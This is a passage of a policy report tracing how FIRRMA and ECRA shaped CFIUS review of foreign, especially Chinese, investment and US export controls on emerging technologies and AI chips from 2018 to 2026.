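ECRA began separately as H.R. 5040, which Representatives Ed Royce and Eliot Engel, the chairman and senior Democrat of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced in February 2018. Its main purpose was to give Commerce's export controls a permanent statute to replace the act that had lapsed in 2001. Brown and Singh had not asked for this, and had written that the legal authority for effective controls already existed. Their influence on ECRA, if any, is probably limited to Section 1758, which came from FIRRMA.

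Pairing FIRRMA with ECRA helped both bills. Hanke reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and other large business groups supported the final FIRRMA partly because it came with ECRA.

On June 27, the day after the House passed its version of FIRRMA by 400 votes to 2, President Trump removed another obstacle by saying he would rely on the new legislation to limit Chinese investment. The White House had announced in May that it would impose its own limits, and was considering using the 1977 emergency powers law to do so. Trump kept the option of acting alone if Congress failed to finish the bill. On August 13, he signed the defense bill, which included FIRRMA and ECRA.

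### What the two laws say

FIRRMA lets CFIUS review a non-controlling investment if it passes two tests. The first concerns the American business, which must work with critical technologies, operate or supply certain critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data about Americans. The second concerns what the investor gets. At least one of these rights is enough:

- access to important technical information that is not public
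- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone to either
- a part in major decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

The second test closely fits Brown and Singh's argument because it depends on access and influence rather than the amount invested. In the hypothetical deal from 2016, a foreign fund bought 8 percent of an image-recognition start-up and took one of its five board seats. The deal would now meet the second test because of the board seat. But if the software was not on an export control list and the company held no sensitive personal data, the deal would fail the first test, and CFIUS still could not review it.

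Section 1758 of ECRA is supposed to fill that gap by adding technologies to the control lists. Commerce leads a continuing process, with the Defense, State and Energy departments, to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United ...". Commerce then controls their export without waiting for allies. Each new control also makes the technology "critical" under FIRRMA, so CFIUS can review minority investments in companies working on it. The government then has three years to persuade other countries to adopt the same control. If it fails, officials may keep the American control where national security warrants it.

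Brown and Singh had described almost the same sequence as Section 1758. They wrote that the government could control a technology alone while it sought an international agreement, a process that could take up to three years and might fail. The resemblance is weak evidence that Section 1758 came from their report, because they were describing what existing law already allowed, and Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, had recommended a similar approach to the Senate in September 2017.

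The two laws also dealt with several of the smaller problems in the report's appendix on CFIUS:

| Problem identified by Brown and Singh | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|
| CFIUS could not review minority stakes | It can if the business and the investor's rights both qualify |
| CFIUS could not review joint ventures abroad | No new power for CFIUS; Section 1758 relies on export controls |
| The government had no agreed list of technologies to protect | A continuing process to identify them, led by Commerce |
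| Companies did not have to report deals | Most filing is still voluntary, but some deals require a short declaration, and CFIUS must look for unreported ones |
| CFIUS had no dedicated funding | Filing fees and more resources |
| CFIUS did not take in allies' views of threats | A formal process for sharing information with allies |
| Complex cases needed more time | The first review lasts up to 45 days instead of 30 |

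Some of these complaints, especially those about the shortage of staff and money, were common in Washington, so Congress did not need the Pentagon study to learn of them. FIRRMA also went beyond the report in places. For example, it let CFIUS review purchases of land near military bases, which Brown and Singh had not discussed in any detail.

Neither law increased federal research spending, the measure Brown and Singh had been most definite about. When Warren asked about it at the January hearing, all four witnesses agreed that the United States should invest more. Hufbauer thought this mattered substantially more than blocking the flow of technology to China.

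## What the two laws have done since August 2018

The Treasury began putting FIRRMA into effect within 60 days of its enactment, with a pilot program that required companies to report certain deals to CFIUS before closing them. All filing had previously been voluntary. The requirement covered foreign investments in American companies that worked with a critical technology in any of 27 listed industries, including semiconductors, telecommunications and biotechnology. It applied even to minority stakes if they came with a board seat or similar rights. Permanent regulations took effect in February 2020.

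In September 2020 the Treasury replaced the industry list with a test based on export licensing. Companies generally have to file if the American business would need a license to send its critical technology to the investor or the investor's main owners, even if they plan to send nothing. A chip company might therefore have to report a Chinese investor but not a Canadian one. Hanke praised the rule as clear. The rule also made CFIUS more dependent on the export control lists.

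### CFIUS filings and Chinese investors

CFIUS has far more capacity than it had in 2016. Hanke quotes a former Treasury official who said the department's CFIUS staff had grown more than fivefold. Some of these staff look for deals that nobody reported. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS says it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

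At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions, and agencies made 40 site visits that year. The government now assigns people to this work, which Brown and Singh had complained it did not do. Even so, most of the companies probably had no visit in 2025.

Companies filed fewer full notices in 2025 (207) than in 2017 (237), though the number peaked at 286 in 2022. In 2025 they also filed 140 declarations, the short form that FIRRMA introduced, and 51 of those were mandatory.

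Chinese investors accounted for 33 notices and five declarations in 2025. That was more notices than investors from any other country, but the totals count a deal again each time the parties withdraw and refile. When each deal is counted once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most. The law firm Pillsbury infers that Chinese buyers withdraw and refile more often than others.

Only eight of the 166 cases involving critical technology companies had a Chinese investor, while 20 had a Japanese one. The published tables do not separate minority stakes from takeovers, so outsiders can't tell how often CFIUS has used its power to review minority stakes, the main power Congress gave it in 2018.

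### The slow start of Section 1758

Commerce took longer to carry out its part. In November 2018 it asked the public how to identify emerging technologies and listed 14 broad fields as examples. One was artificial intelligence, which included computer vision, speech processing and much else. Commerce received more than 200 comments.

The first control that Commerce imposed alone, in January 2020, was much narrower. It covered software specially designed to automate the analysis of geospatial images, such as satellite photographs, and only if the software let users train a neural network to find objects in them. It did not cover image recognition in general.

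In August 2020 Commerce asked for comments on foundational technologies, the category Congress had created to deal with joint ventures in China. A year later, Hanke told a congressional commission that Commerce had not controlled any of them. He acknowledged that Commerce had reported controls on 36 emerging technologies, but most had gone through international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member countries must all agree. Section 1758 was supposed to let Commerce impose controls without waiting for that agreement.

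Commerce continued to add export controls a few at a time. In October 2021 it controlled software for machines that assemble genetic material. In 2022 it stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational", and that August it controlled two semiconductor materials, software for designing the most advanced chips, and a type of engine technology. All of these controls followed international agreements. In September 2024 it tried a faster route for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, coordinating with a smaller group of like-minded countries.

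There is a good case for narrow controls. Paine, Townsend and Xu point out in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (2025) that the same AI algorithms can run consumer products and weapons, so restrictions on a whole field could hold back much of the civilian economy. A broad control on machine learning could also require American companies to get licenses before discussing ordinary work with their foreign engineers. Hanke himself in most respects prefers controls shared with allies, because they don't put American companies at a disadvantage.

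His underlying objection is to using one list for two purposes. An export control can stop a sale, so it needs to be narrow. CFIUS jurisdiction only allows officials to examine an investment, and most investments they examine go ahead. A list broad enough to let CFIUS examine promising start-ups would restrict trade far too much if it were also used for export controls.

### The 10 percent stake, five years later

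Hanke described a hypothetical deal in which a state-owned company from China or Russia buys 10 percent of the voting shares in a Silicon Valley start-up developing advanced machine learning or quantum computing, and takes a seat on its board. Like the 8 percent stake in the image-recognition start-up, this deal would escape CFIUS review if the technology were not under export control. Hanke called this an unlikely worst case. He also thought that most venture deals in technology were probably outside CFIUS's jurisdiction in 2021, and that the committee had probably never reviewed a minority investment on the basis of a Section 1758 control.

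His example still largely holds for machine learning in 2026. The definition of critical technologies in the CFIUS report for 2025 is still based mainly on export control lists, with Section 1758 technologies as one category. The committee's chair may recommend technologies to Commerce for control, but cannot add them. A start-up's uncontrolled machine-learning method therefore remains outside the definition.

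Such a deal could also be subject to review if the start-up held sensitive personal data about Americans, or if the investor negotiated enough extra rights to gain control. The quantum part of the example has also changed, because a company developing the more capable quantum computers may now be working with a controlled technology.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the most advanced closed AI models to the list by controlling their weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026, which probably also eliminated the clearest ground for reviewing a minority stake in a leading AI developer.

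### What happened to venture investment

Chinese investors pulled back even though CFIUS could not review many of their deals. The best evidence is a study by Fiona Paine, which she summarizes with her co-authors Townsend and Xu. She compared American industries targeted by FIRRMA's filing requirement with other American industries, before and after the law.

Chinese venture firms funded about 39 percent fewer start-ups in the targeted industries, relative to the others. The total number of start-ups that received venture money fell by 10 percent. Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10 percent of rounds in the targeted industries, so the loss of 39 percent of their deals would explain a fall of about 4 percent at most, even if none of those start-ups had found other money.

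Paine attributes much of the rest to broken partnerships. American venture firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in American start-ups by about 29 percent compared with their investment abroad. They lost, among other things, help in entering the Chinese market. Biotechnology start-ups with Chinese investors had been 22 percent more likely to register drug trials in China. Start-ups that had raised Chinese money also had more trouble finding new investors, and some suspended drug projects or licensed them to other companies.

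Comparing industries helps separate FIRRMA's effect from other causes. China tightened controls on money leaving the country in late 2016, almost two years before the law, and relations between the two governments were worsening. Both should have reduced Chinese investment in targeted and untargeted industries alike. Beijing's 2017 restrictions were strictest on property, hotels and entertainment and favored technology, so they are unlikely to explain a steeper fall in semiconductor or biotechnology investment.

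Political hostility is harder to rule out because it was also strongest in sensitive industries. A Chinese fund might have avoided an American chip company in 2019 because it feared later export controls or bad publicity, regardless of CFIUS's powers. The size of the fall suggests that much of FIRRMA's effect came from deterrence. Investors and start-ups may have given up on deals that the committee would have cleared or had no power to review.

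*Selective Scrutiny*, an event study of technology acquisitions from 2013 to 2023, found that Chinese companies sharply reduced their purchases in the United States after FIRRMA, while the effect on companies from allied countries was much weaker. This comparison is less useful for isolating the law's effect, because capital controls and worsening relations affected Chinese buyers but not British or Canadian ones, and CFIUS could already review takeovers before 2018.

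There is some evidence of a security benefit. Paine and colleagues describe research by Akcigit and others on foreign companies that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. After an investment, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country, and for Chinese companies the effect was two to three times the average. Corporate investors like these can use new technology more readily than ordinary venture funds.

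Paine also looked at American and Chinese biotechnology start-ups that worked on similar treatments and shared a Chinese investor. Before FIRRMA, when the American company made progress, the Chinese one tended to as well. The link weakened after the law, and the Chinese companies fell further behind. That fits Brown and Singh's theory that investors pass on what they learn, although drug development is weak evidence about military technology.

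Kateeva, a start-up founded by scientists trained at MIT, shows how hard it can be to decide whether to block a Chinese investment. It made printers for manufacturing display screens and struggled to find enough American money to expand. In 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display makers. Chinese investors strengthened their control in 2019, senior engineers left, and key manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China. The case illustrates Brown and Singh's concern better than any example in their report, but blocking the investment might have left Kateeva without the money to grow.

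Whether the benefits exceed the costs depends on the security cost of lost technology, which nobody knows. In the model by Akcigit and colleagues, higher barriers to foreign corporate investors make sense if that cost is as high as 2.3 percent of GDP, a figure based on past American spending on nuclear deterrence. If the cost is more modest, the model supports lower barriers.

### How ECRA came to govern AI chips

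ECRA's largest effects have come from its general authority, which lets Commerce control exports of goods, software and technology, as well as some activities of Americans abroad. On October 7, 2022, BIS used this authority to restrict sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, and to limit the help Americans could give advanced chip factories there. BIS tightened the rules a year later.

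Commerce listed these chips to protect "regional stability", an older ground for export controls, rather than through the Section 1758 process. CFIUS's definition of critical technologies still includes items controlled for that reason. A start-up that designs advanced AI chips can therefore fall under the committee's jurisdiction, while one that writes uncontrolled machine-learning software for them does not.

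The controls have loosened at times as well as tightened. The January 2025 framework would have extended chip licensing to the whole world, but the Trump administration abandoned it. A year later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license to export advanced chips when the seller knows a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units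 of total processing performance, roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the work over several sites.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days to get a license. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

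ECRA put Commerce in charge of these controls, but BIS (2026) says in its announcement of the remote-access rule that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill.

### The return of outbound controls

Congress dropped government control over American business deals abroad from FIRRMA, but President Biden revived the idea in August 2023, when he ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and certain kinds of AI. The Treasury's rules, which took effect in January 2025, ban some investments and require Americans to report others. They cover some joint ventures as well as purchases of shares.

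Under the joint-venture clause of 2018, CFIUS would have reviewed deals one by one. The newer program leaves investors to decide whether the rules ban an investment, require a report or do neither. That avoids much of the caseload that IBM's Christopher Padilla had predicted. But an American company can still license technology to a Chinese partner without triggering the program if it makes no covered investment, so export controls still have to cover such licensing.

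Biden's order relied on emergency powers, as export controls had before ECRA. In December 2025, Congress gave the outbound investment program its own statute. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the law extended the program to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to more technologies. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed rules to carry out the law, covering hypersonic systems, supercomputing and biotechnology as well as AI. The rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, such as stock purchases. The public had until December 7 to comment (U.S. Treasury, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, 2026).

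Rhodium Group had expected competition with China to limit President Trump's willingness to trade away technology controls. In Rhodium's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud call the proposed bans "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that had mostly taken a relaxed approach.

### Faster reviews and a wider reach

The administration wants CFIUS to be quicker with friendly investors and tougher on China. Trump's America First Investment Policy, issued in February 2025, called for a "fast track" for investors from allied countries. The Treasury began a Known Investor pilot program that year, in which investors provide detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file, so officials don't have to collect it all from scratch each time. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment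 next year, official says*, reports that the full program is due in 2027 and is meant for frequent filers.

The same policy proposed letting CFIUS address a wider range of emerging and foundational technologies and giving it more power over new facilities that foreign companies build in the United States. Substantial changes of this kind would probably need another act of Congress. Hanke had already suggested an act in 2021 that would revive the Senate's plan to let CFIUS add technologies itself.

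A new law along these lines would close the gap in his 10 percent example. It would also revive the objection that start-ups could not easily tell whether they had to worry about CFIUS, and Paine's results suggest that such uncertainty can deter American as well as Chinese investors. More cases would also be a practical problem, since a start-up that is running out of cash can't easily wait through a long review. Lapses in government funding in late 2025 and early 2026 paused the deadlines for active CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in total.
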